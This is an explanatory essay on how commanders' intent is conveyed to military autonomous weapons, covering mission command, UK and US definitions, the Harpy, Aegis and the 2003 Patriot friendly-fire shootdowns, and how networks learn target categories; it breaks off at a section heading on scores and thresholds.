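# How human intent is transferred into military autonomous systems: decisions fixed in advance and intent extended to unforeseen situations

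## Commander's intent and the two ways of giving it to a machine

Military autonomous systems are machines that carry out some part of a military task without a person directing each step. They range from guns that shoot down missiles close to a warship to loitering munitions, which are small expendable aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and dive into it. Some are autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets after activation without further action by an operator. The people who send out a military autonomous system often cannot correct it afterwards, because the enemy jams the radio link or events move faster than a person can react. They therefore have to convey their intent beforehand, which they can do in two broad ways. They can fix in advance what the machine will do under which conditions, or they can give it a goal, a purpose or a set of examples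 to apply to circumstances nobody listed.

Armies faced much the same choice with human subordinates long before they had autonomous machines, and the military's terms for intent come from that older problem.

### Intent among human commanders

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. It lets subordinates act when their orders no longer fit the situation. Mission command is a style of command based on this intent, in which superiors state what they want done and why, and subordinates choose how to do it.

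The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019), the service's manual on command, traces mission command to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Prussian reformers realised that a commander in the field often understood the battle better than the general staff and could respond faster without waiting for permission. Their method was later called *Auftragstaktik*, or "mission tactics". A superior gave a subordinate a clear goal, the resources for it and a time limit, and left the planning to the subordinate. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, made the best-known argument for this approach. He held that no plan holds with any certainty past the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so each battle creates a new situation that someone on the spot has to judge. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888.

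Auftragstaktik required leaders to adapt to the situation as they saw it, even where this broke earlier instructions, because an order is only a means to an end. Suppose a unit is ordered to hold a bridge to keep the enemy off the near bank. If the enemy starts crossing by boat two miles upstream, a unit that stays on the bridge obeys the order but defeats its purpose. The officer who gave the order may not know about the boats, and the crossing may be over before a report goes up and a new order comes down. The U.S. Army therefore expects initiative even in tightly controlled operations when "existing orders no longer make sense in the context of execution". Its 1905 field regulations told officers who could not foresee the circumstances to "lay stress upon the object to be attained" and leave the means open.

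The manual reprints an exchange of letters from 1864 that shows the method working. Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and break it up, and proposed to "leave you free to execute it in your own way". Sherman sent back a plan and added that, since Grant wanted all the armies to work together, he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else. A subordinate who understands the commander's intent this well can handle much that the letter leaves out.

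Subordinates do not always act as their commander intended. Historians disagree about how consistently the German army practised mission command, and at Königgrätz in 1866 Prince Frederick Charles, who commanded one of the Prussian armies, attacked on his own initiative and nearly lost the battle before another army arrived. In a study published in 2000, Shattuck and Woods gave company commanders a battalion order that included the battalion commander's intent, then changed the situation. The company commanders' actions matched that intent in only 34 per cent of cases, even though they shared a profession and a language with their superior. Inferring intent is difficult partly because much of it goes unspoken. An order to take a hill, for example, usually implies that the company should not lose half its soldiers doing so. People learn to recognise such implied limits by training and serving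 together, which is why the Army lists competence, mutual trust and shared understanding among the conditions of mission command.

Army commanders vary how much freedom they give subordinates depending on the operation. They keep close control of operations that need precise timing between units, such as breaching a fortified line or crossing a river, and allow more freedom in a pursuit.

### Pre-programmed delegation and extrapolation

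Pre-programmed delegation transfers intent by fixing before launch which conditions trigger which action. Suppose a commander wants an enemy air-defence battery out of action. Staff and engineers translate this into conditions a sensor or clock can check: a radio pulse of a certain frequency, inside a certain area, before a certain time. The machine attacks when all the conditions hold. It contains no representation of the commander's purpose, only the instructions people derived from that purpose for the situations they foresaw.

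In extrapolation, people transfer intent by giving the machine examples, a goal or a purpose, which it applies to situations nobody specified. This does not require the machine to understand anything. A recognition program trained on thousands of photographs of tanks may correctly classify a tank seen from an angle that none of them showed. A planning program told to reach a point without being seen will pick a route that nobody drew.

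The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp, because a fixed rule also covers situations its author never imagined. A rule about radar pulses applies to every radar that emits them, whoever owns it. But anyone who reads the rule can work out what the machine will do with a given pulse. When the machine is given a goal or a set of example photographs instead, people usually have to run the software to find out what it will do.

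### The former UK doctrine

The UK Ministry of Defence once made almost exactly this distinction. Its 2017 doctrine publication *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (JDP 0-30.2) defined an automated system as one that responds to sensor inputs and "is programmed to logically follow a predefined set of rules". It defined an autonomous system as one that "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and uses that understanding, along with its perception of its surroundings, to take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. Under this definition, the system chooses among alternatives and does not depend on human oversight, though oversight may still be present.

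In its doctrine, the ministry wrote that knowing an automated system's rules means "its output is predictable". For an autonomous unmanned aircraft, it wrote that the overall activity "will be predictable" although "individual actions may not be". A commander would therefore know roughly what the aircraft was going to bring about without knowing each step, which is also what a commander expects of a good subordinate under mission command. The ministry gave no argument for this expectation, and for an armed aircraft one of those individual actions is the strike. Even an automated system's output is predictable only to someone who knows the inputs as well as the rules, and a commander who knows exactly which conditions trigger the system may not know what will meet them an hour later.

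Most of the criticism concerned how far the definition was from current technology. The same publication stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapon systems and no intention of developing them, and that such systems did not yet exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons law, argued in *Shifting definitions* (2018) that this distance made British restraint meaningless. It said a promise not to acquire such weapons could look progressive "without actually applying any constraint" on increasingly autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, objected to the demand that a weapon be "aware and show intention", according to Army Technology's account of a 2018 House of Lords inquiry into AI. The Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with the rest of the world's.

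Five years later the researcher Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told another Lords inquiry that the British bar for classing a weapon as autonomous was very high and possibly unattainable. One of his examples was the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles and, in its automatic mode, can detect, track and engage them without immediate human supervision. British doctrine classed it as automated, while the United States lists it among its defensive autonomous weapon systems.

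The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)* (2017), and the publication's official web page lists *UK Air Power* (JDP 0-30) as its replacement. Officials had begun to loosen the definition in 2018, when a concept note on human-machine teaming treated autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task. Article 36 welcomed the shift. No new official definition followed, and in the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), ministers refused to adopt one, saying that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban. They also worried that such a ban could cover systems because of what they might do, even if the armed forces never let them do it.

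The critics were right about policy, because a threshold that no weapon meets doesn't regulate any weapons. But no weapon could meet it because it included the word "understanding". Without that word, the contrast between following predefined rules and acting from a stated aim describes existing machines.

### Supervision and learned software

How intent reaches a machine is a separate question from whether a human supervises it, though the two are easily confused. American policy classifies weapons by supervision. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Neither definition depends on how the machine arrives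 at a target.

Cases from Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) show how freely the two questions vary:

- The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition in use since the early 1990s, finds and destroys radar emitters by itself. Under the American definition it is arguably autonomous, yet it works from a fixed description of its target and would count as automated under the old British one.
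- Russia's V2U also attacks without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence, but it reportedly uses AI to perceive and select its targets.
- Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and could carry out the whole mission alone. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each engagement.

A policy change could remove the operator's veto over the Altius at any time, without changing its software or how its makers gave it a description of a target. Just Security also reports that the White House told the Pentagon in a memorandum to review and update the directive within 90 days, so the American categories may change again.

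The distinction between fixing decisions in advance and extending intent to unforeseen situations may also be confused with the distinction between hand-written software and software learned from data. Learned software often extrapolates, but it doesn't always, and hand-written software can extrapolate too. Engineers can train a neural network to reproduce a complete table of decisions, and on the cases in that table the network only carries out choices they have already made. A hand-written route planner can take a goal and a map and produce a path that its programmers never considered.

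Most real systems mix the two approaches, often within a single attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. According to Just Security, the drones also had enough AI to adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, to identify and prioritise targets by computer vision, and to detonate on impact. The software thus extended the operators' choice of targets to whatever the camera showed on the way in. "Pre-programmed" and "extrapolating" therefore describe particular functions of a weapon better than whole weapons.

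### Failure measured against intent

A strike by an autonomous weapon can go against the commander's intent even when nothing has malfunctioned. American policy covers such strikes under the term "unintended engagement", which the glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense directive defines as the use of force against people or things that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The 2012 edition covered only force "resulting in damage" and named only human operators. The 2023 edition adds commanders and drops the reference to damage, so a near miss now seems to count.

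In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for United Nations talks in Geneva, the United States argued that the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders" and operators. The delegation preferred to speak of human judgment over force rather than human control over the weapon. The paper concludes that even an attack on an authorised target can be unintended if the facts have changed significantly since the authorisation, for instance because the two sides have negotiated a ceasefire. This can happen even when the weapon works exactly as designed.

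DefenseScoop, in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), quoted the matching design requirement. Weapons must complete their engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If they cannot, they must break off or get more input from the operator.

The definition has two limits. It covers only the use of force, so a weapon that returns without attacking its commander's most important target has not committed an unintended engagement. It also assumes that someone can say what the commander intended, which is not always possible. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The order could mean destroying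 those tanks wherever they went or breaking up a formation that no longer exists, and the swarm would have to act on one of these readings.

### The radar and the air corridor

One example can illustrate these distinctions across the different methods of transfer. A commander orders a loitering munition to stop an enemy radar from watching an air corridor for one hour. The commander wants friendly aircraft to fly through unseen during that hour. Staff could load the munition with the radar's pulse pattern, a search area and a time limit. They could also try to load some version of the commander's purpose. After launch, one of four things changes.

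1. **The radar moves beside a hospital.** The commander still wants the corridor unwatched, but not at the price of a hospital ward. The radar remains a military target. The law of war forbids the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, so the answer depends on the size of the warhead, the distance to the building and how much hangs on the flight. Most commanders would want the munition to hold off and the decision to come back to them. They might be quite content for it to go on circling, since a radar crew that switches off for fear of attack is not watching the corridor either.

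2. **The two sides agree a ceasefire.** The commander wants no attack at all. The radar has not moved, it is still transmitting and it still belongs to the enemy. Nothing that the munition's sensors could pick up from the radar has changed, because the change consists of an agreement between people somewhere else.

3. **A passive sensor takes over the radar's job.** Passive sensors transmit nothing. They detect aircraft by their heat, or by the radio signals the aircraft themselves give off. The enemy turns the radar off and goes on watching. Destroying the radar would now do nothing for the aircraft in the corridor, and what the commander wants is to have the new sensor blinded, or at the very least to hear that the corridor is still under watch. Whether the original order also gives permission to attack a kind of object it never mentioned is harder to say. A human subordinate would look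 to the rules of engagement, and would ask if there was time.

4. **Friendly troops capture the radar and use it.** The commander wants it left alone. The enemy can no longer watch the corridor with it, so the order has already achieved its purpose, and the people now sitting at the radar are on the commander's own side. Its pulses are the same as before.

Any strike on the radar after the ceasefire or after the capture would be an unintended engagement. A strike beside the hospital would be one if it caused more harm than the commander and the law accept. In all three cases the commander wants less force than the order allowed, so a munition that did nothing would give little cause for complaint. With the passive sensor, a munition that did nothing would harm nobody it was not meant to harm, and there would be no unintended engagement under the American definition, but the enemy would see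 every aircraft that flew through.

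## Decisions fixed before launch: signatures, areas and time limits

One way to prepare the munition sent against the enemy radar is to fix its settings before launch. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, so there is a combat record to judge them by. Some of the best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

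### The engagement rule

Such a weapon goes through the same short sequence again and again. Its sensor takes a reading, for example the frequency and spacing of the radar pulses that reach its antenna. Its software compares the reading with a target profile, which is the set of sensor readings that the system treats as a target, and works out a score for how well the two match. The software then checks where the object is and what time it is. If all the checks succeed, the weapon attacks. Written as a rule:

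*Engage only if* S(x) > θ, *and* p lies in A, *and* t₁ ≤ t ≤ t₂.

Here x is the sensor reading, S(x) is its match score, and θ is the threshold the score has to exceed. The object's position is p, and A is the permitted area. The time is t, and the permitted window runs from t₁ to t₂. The weapon's behaviour depends only on x, p and t, so a change in the world that leaves all three the same doesn't change what the weapon does.

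No reading matches a profile perfectly, because noise and distance distort the pulses and a radar crew can change its settings. With a high θ the weapon rejects some enemy radars, and with a low θ it may accept a friendly or civilian one. The best value depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other and on the ratio of harmless to hostile emitters. Whoever sets θ has to guess at both, possibly before the war has started.

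Several people set these terms, sometimes years apart. Designers choose the sensor, write the scoring function S and usually set θ. Planners choose which profiles to load, draw A on a map and enter the times. The commander approves the area and times, orders the attack and can cancel it before launch. This division varies between weapons, but commanders generally have more say over where and when the weapon attacks than over what counts as a match.

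### Harpy, Phalanx and Aegis

The Israeli Harpy follows this sequence closely, according to Defense Update's *Harpy Air Defense Suppression System*. Its crew plan the mission in a ground control centre, then program and test each munition before launch. A rocket booster launches the munition, which flies itself to a patrol area the crew have marked with waypoints. It can stay there for several hours while its seeker searches for radar signals. When the seeker detects a suspicious signal, the software compares it with a library of hostile emitters and ranks the threat before the munition attacks.

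*HARPY NG* (2025), a sales brochure from the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls the Harpy a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". A separate IAI product page advertises a use very close to the radar example, "creating a safe corridor inside enemy airspace". According to *HARPY*, a page from another vendor, Palladyne AI, crews can launch the weapon "without prior intelligence on the target's location". The rule makes this possible because p only has to fall somewhere inside A.

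A radar crew can defeat a weapon that homes on pulses by switching the radar off. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes the manufacturer's smaller version, which adds a daylight and infrared camera and can strike "emitting and non-emitting targets". The software compares the camera's readings with a different kind of profile, but the rule still depends on a match between a reading and a profile.

Defensive systems use the same rule with different terms. Phalanx, the ship's gun, looks for fast objects closing on the ship, so its target profile is mostly movement. The permitted area surrounds the ship and moves with it, and the time window lasts as long as the crew leave the automatic mode on. Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, can also engage without a human under defined conditions, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to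 Congress by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Defensive systems are allowed to do this because they are fast. The United States argued in its 2018 paper for the Geneva talks that they hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

The rule works less well near an aircraft carrier than on the open sea, where a captain would want to spare hardly anything that flies straight at the ship at high speed. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea, one of which was descending towards its carrier. The missiles destroyed one jet and narrowly missed the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025), and nobody died. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the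 incident to many causes, some of them systemic, so the case doesn't show that the software alone was at fault. But it does show how much harder it is to tell friend from enemy when friendly aircraft fly the same paths as enemy missiles.

Fixed rules have the practical advantage that two munitions with the same settings behave alike. Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, pointed out that a soldier who has trained on one M777 howitzer can operate any other. With weapons that learn in the field, he argued, the soldier would also have to know what each individual weapon had learned.

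### Legal judgement made in advance

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, and a Harpy cannot make this distinction. The United States argued in 2018 that the machine does not have to, because people can make the distinction beforehand when they choose the area or signature.

The American paper gives an example of each. If planners confine a weapon to an enemy headquarters complex, everything inside the boundary belongs to a military objective, and using the weapon there resembles shelling the complex with artillery. If planners instead choose a signature, a characteristic specific to a military objective such as radio frequencies "generally not found naturally or among civilian objects", the weapon may search a wider area, because only a military object should set it off. The paper adds that taking control away from a person can sometimes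 carry out that person's intention better. For example, a system in American fighter jets takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns them once the danger has passed.

The argument is sound but limited. Nobody requires a shell to understand the law, and a commander who has studied a headquarters complex for a week may judge it better than a soldier who has just arrived. But the collision system works so well because pilots almost never want to fly into the ground, while a commander's wish to destroy a radar depends much more on the circumstances.

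Few search areas consist only of military objectives, so in ordinary country, with villages and roads, the choice of target depends almost entirely on the signature. A signature can show that an object is a military radar but not who is near it, so it can't show whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. People would have to judge that before launch for every place in the area where a radar might be, but if they launch the munition because they don't know where the radar is, they can't know who is near it either.

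### Advance control directives

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, has developed this approach furthest. In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), she proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive" before they deploy an autonomous system beyond their reach. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. Patients began writing these in the 1970s, largely to refuse measures such as tube feeding and resuscitation near the end of life.

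A long planning process produces the directive. A commander works with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience to run the machine through simulated missions. They slow the simulation down if the machine reacts faster than a person can follow, as a countermeasure against missiles does, and speed it up if the machine spends weeks crossing an ocean, so that the commander has time to think about each decision without waiting weeks to see it. The group then fixes the conditions that trigger each action and the order of the actions. On the mission, the machine compares what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, carries out the actions specified for them and keeps a record for when contact resumes.

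Devitt says the directive should describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather in which the authorisation holds, the permitted types of mission and the legal obligations. It should also record the commander's goals, values and appetite for risk, and say who is responsible for which function. Her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners and torpedoes that disable a ship. She argues that if a force considers an autonomous weapon justified in a given case, it ought to have a directive that spells out why, but she does not argue for any particular weapon.

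A directive contains many engagement rules, whereas a Harpy's settings amount to one, and each rule is tied to a scenario that somebody thought through. This is an improvement, because a planner who has watched a radar drive up to a hospital in a simulation will probably write a rule about hospitals. A machine that only follows fixed rules can't consult the commander's goals and values, so they affect its behaviour only where somebody has already converted them into a distance, a threshold or a time. Their main readers would be the people who write the settings and those who later ask who is responsible for a programmed decision.

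### Deciding for an imagined situation

Fixing decisions before launch assumes that people can decide well about circumstances they have only imagined. The assumption has some merit, because planners in an office are rested, have time and legal advice, and can change their minds. As Devitt argues, training can speed up a reflex but can't do much for slow, reflective reasoning, so that reasoning has to happen earlier.

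Devitt acknowledges that advance directives have a discouraging record in medicine. She cites a palliative-care journal article by R. Sean Morrison, who calls them "clear, simple, and wrong" in its title. They have helped some groups, such as people with dementia, but a good deal of evidence suggests that they often fail to change the outcomes that matter. Choices near the end of life shift quickly with the patient's condition, and doctors and patients find it very hard to talk through enough of the possible combinations of illness and treatment. Devitt warns militaries to take these problems seriously.

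Her answer is that machines can be limited in ways patients can't. Planners might find a subset of functions they can plan for acceptably, and, unlike a patient, the machine won't change its mind or depart from what they authorised. The first point is persuasive because a narrower task leaves fewer situations to imagine, and shooting down missiles over open water is far narrower than hunting radars across inhabited country for six hours. The second point doesn't solve the problem with care directives, which is that the plan often doesn't fit the situation, however reliably it is carried out. In a hospital, a relative or doctor also reads the directive at the bedside and works out what the patient would have wanted, whereas a munition following a fixed rule has no one to interpret it.

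Soldiers have had similar trouble with detailed plans. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster. Engineers have also misjudged how crews would use their systems. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran. In *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the Patriot's computer ran, until it could no longer track missiles precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they didn't rush to release it because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long without restarting it, as the crew at Dhahran did.

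### The radar example under a fixed rule

The table follows the munition in the radar example through the four changes, supposing that the radar stays inside the search area throughout.

| Change after launch | Checks | What the munition does | What the commander wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The radar moves beside a hospital | All pass | Attacks | Usually to hold off and refer the decision back |
| The two sides agree a ceasefire | All pass | Attacks | No attack |
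| A passive sensor takes over | No pulses, so no match | Circles until the hour is up | The new sensor blinded, or at least a warning |
| Friendly troops capture the radar | All pass | Attacks | The radar left alone |

The munition gets all four cases wrong, or three if the harm at the hospital is small enough to accept. It does not malfunction in any of them, and the failures have different causes.

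Planners could have prevented the strike beside the hospital by excluding a circle around every mapped hospital from the permitted area, since the rule already checks positions. Careful preparation of this kind reduces the risk of such strikes, but a field hospital that opened yesterday won't be on the map, and an enemy who learns of the circles can park radars inside them. A circle is also cruder than the commander's own judgement.

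Preparation helps much less with the ceasefire, because no target profile can include an agreement between governments. Of the limits fixed before launch, only the time limit offers any protection. The munition stays dangerous for as long as it is allowed to search, whether that is an hour or a whole day. A shorter window reduces the risk, but the munition will then miss radars that come on late. Planners could also make it wait for a confirming signal before it strikes, but an enemy could then prevent the strike by jamming the link. A duty to stop or ask when an authorisation may be out of date raises further problems.

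The rule fails against the passive sensor because the profile describes the radar, while the commander wants to protect the corridor. Attacking the radar protected the corridor as long as the enemy used the radar to watch it. Once the enemy switches to the passive sensor, the munition circles over a working sensor and reports nothing. A camera like the Mini Harpy's might make matters worse, since the munition could then find the silent radar and destroy it to no purpose. The munition would attack the new sensor only if someone had thought to load a profile for it.

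An added condition not to attack objects that identify themselves as friendly would probably not protect the captured radar, because troops who had just taken it over would have no means of identifying it as friendly. The munition would then treat the lack of identification as a sign that the radar was hostile. The Patriot had a condition of this kind in 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

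A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and a set of missile launchers. In Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but it was allowed to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars much as the Harpy does.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, the Patriot air-defence system's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they were based on the many types available worldwide. The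 Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures, but as it began its descent at about 18,000 feet, its path matched these criteria. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The crew had about one minute and could check little in that time. The battery queried the aircraft using the encrypted identification code and got no answer, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power in a way that the cockpit didn't display. The battery had not loaded the unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The crew could have waited, and the board thought that the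 computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits may die if the target is a real anti-radiation missile, and the Army had taught its crews to engage early and trust the system.

Two days later, an American F-16 pilot showed that a person on the spot can also misread a radar signal, making nearly the same mistake as in the captured-radar case. A Patriot radar locked on to the jet, and the pilot mistook it for an enemy missile system and fired a missile that destroyed friendly equipment. Nobody was hurt.

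In the third incident, on 2 April, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before anything fired. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for over 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that electromagnetic interference produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and with a track on the screen, a launcher that became ready would fire. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

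U.S. Central Command's summary of its investigation gives a different account of the order. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the summary, two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and grew more confident because the others agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars working close together could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the agreement between the batteries was very weak evidence that the target was a missile. If Hawley is right about the order, this was a clear failure to pass on intent, because the officer meant one thing by "ready" and the machine's settings gave the word another effect.

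### How rare an error has to be

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, compared the incidents with the scale of the operation. In 30 days, the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, eight with confirmed success, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable error was likely to happen at some point.

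The same firing threshold can produce very different shares of friendly shootdowns, depending on the number of missiles and friendly flights. Suppose there are h enemy missiles and n friendly flights, and the system has a probability f of mistaking any one flight for a missile. If it catches every missile, it fires at about h + fn objects, and the share of them that are missiles is h / (h + fn). In 2003, two friendly shootdowns in 41,000 flights put f at about 1 in 20,500, which is a rough figure because many flights never came near a Patriot. Even at that low rate, two of the eleven objects shot down were friendly. At one error in a thousand flights, there would have been 41 friendly aircraft to nine missiles. With 500 incoming missiles and the same number of flights, the 2003 error rate would have meant two mistakes among 502 engagements.

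The Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks. The board called its operating protocol "largely automatic", which suited those attacks but not the war in Iraq. Hawley traces the mismatch to an earlier design. A contractor's engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Hardly anything friendly flies that high, and in a nuclear war commanders would accept mistakes that they wouldn't accept otherwise. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it against Scuds in 1991 because they had too little time for anything else, and its apparent success led the Army to trust it.

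### Bad rules or bad training

In its 2018 paper, the United States said that failures like the Patriot accidents often result from operator error, and that better training and closer adherence to established procedures could prevent them. Closer adherence would not have prevented the Tornado shootdown. Central Command's investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

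Training deserves more of the blame. The British board found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not covered how to recognise false alarms. Hawley adds that after 1991 the Army reduced the training and experience of its Patriot crews, and that the remaining training relied on rote drills. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. A crew that had practised on false alarms might have held fire for those few extra seconds. Even so, Hawley doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable at catching the rare errors of a machine that is nearly always right. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on air-defence systems, similarly concludes that human control over them has become effectively meaningless in some situations.

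The British board listed the missile criteria first among the contributory factors and thought they should have been much tighter, given the weapons Iraq was known to have. Ding's *Machine Failing* quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that operational testing had already shown that Patriots might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training. Ding attributes this to the way the Army bought software. The contractor, Raytheon, built to a specification, and soldiers tried the result only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. On this account, the criteria and the training were both poor because the developers left the crews to deal with whatever the software got wrong.

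The Tornado shootdown is better explained as a failure of the rule. The software classified an ordinary landing approach as an attack, and the crew lacked both the information and the time to overrule it. In the F/A-18 case, tighter criteria for a missile's flight path may not have helped, because the radar showed a missile that wasn't there. The launch followed from a misunderstanding or a shared mistake among people. Better procedures could well have saved that pilot, although the standby order was a new procedure, introduced to make the automatic mode safer.

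The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations covered what Britain could change: a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure, a check of the equipment with a controller after take-off, and closer coordination of airspace. To get the Patriot's criteria changed, the British could only send the Americans their report and follow up on the response. The Defense Science Board asked for safe return corridors, "more operator involvement and control", and a repair of the identification system, which had been known for years to perform poorly in exercises. The Army began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications and added oversight to the decision to fire. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not much longer, and that the same kinds of incident recurred in tests of new software whenever events did not go as scripted.

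Identifying friendly aircraft remains a weak point. After friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in 2026, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* asked whether the jets had failed to answer the identification query or whether the crew or software that sent it had failed to recognise the answer. It was not yet clear whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter had fired.

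The U.S. Air Force, which controlled the airspace, imposed the most drastic remedy in 2003. After a Patriot shot down an F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This removed the danger to friendly aircraft but also most of the system's value, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Hawley notes that Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles.

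## Target categories learned from examples

The Patriot's designers described an anti-radiation missile by its flight path and a few other features, but their description also fitted a Tornado jet coming in to land. Describing a target in camera images is harder, because nobody can write down measurements that fit every picture of a tank and no picture of a tractor. Engineers therefore usually use labelled pictures to train a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers, to tell the two apart.

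When staff order such a weapon to "attack armoured vehicles in this area before 14:00", they fix the area and the time, but the weapon contains no definition of "armoured vehicle". Its network extrapolates the category from its training examples to vehicles that none of them showed. The order can still look exactly like a fixed rule because it has the same three conditions as the Harpy's.

### How a network learns a category

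People first go through the training pictures, draw a box around each vehicle and enter what it is. The network takes in the pixels and produces a score S(x) between 0 and 1 for the category. At first its adjustable numbers are random, so the scores are useless. A training program measures how bad they are with a quantity called the loss. For a single category, each picture usually adds

*−ln S(x)* if the label is "armoured vehicle", and *−ln(1 − S(x))* if it is anything else.

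A tank scored at 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, one scored at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one scored at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would alter the loss, shifts every number slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

The network learns to rely on whatever in the pictures goes with the label, since nothing in this procedure refers to armour, guns or the enemy. If most of the tanks in the training set stand in mud and most of the cars on tarmac, the network can lower its loss by responding to mud as well as to turrets. Engineers may not notice this until the network is given a picture of a car in mud.

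The labels also contain decisions that a commander might expect to make, such as whether the category includes an armoured ambulance, a burnt-out tank, or a farm tractor with steel plates welded on to protect it from mines. If the labelling instructions cover the tractor, a person has made that decision, though probably without knowing anything about the operation. If no instruction or picture covers it, nobody has decided, and its score will depend on which training vehicles it resembles.

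Categories can be very broad. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report from Ukraine, gives "river", "military truck" and "person" as examples.

### Scores and thresholds

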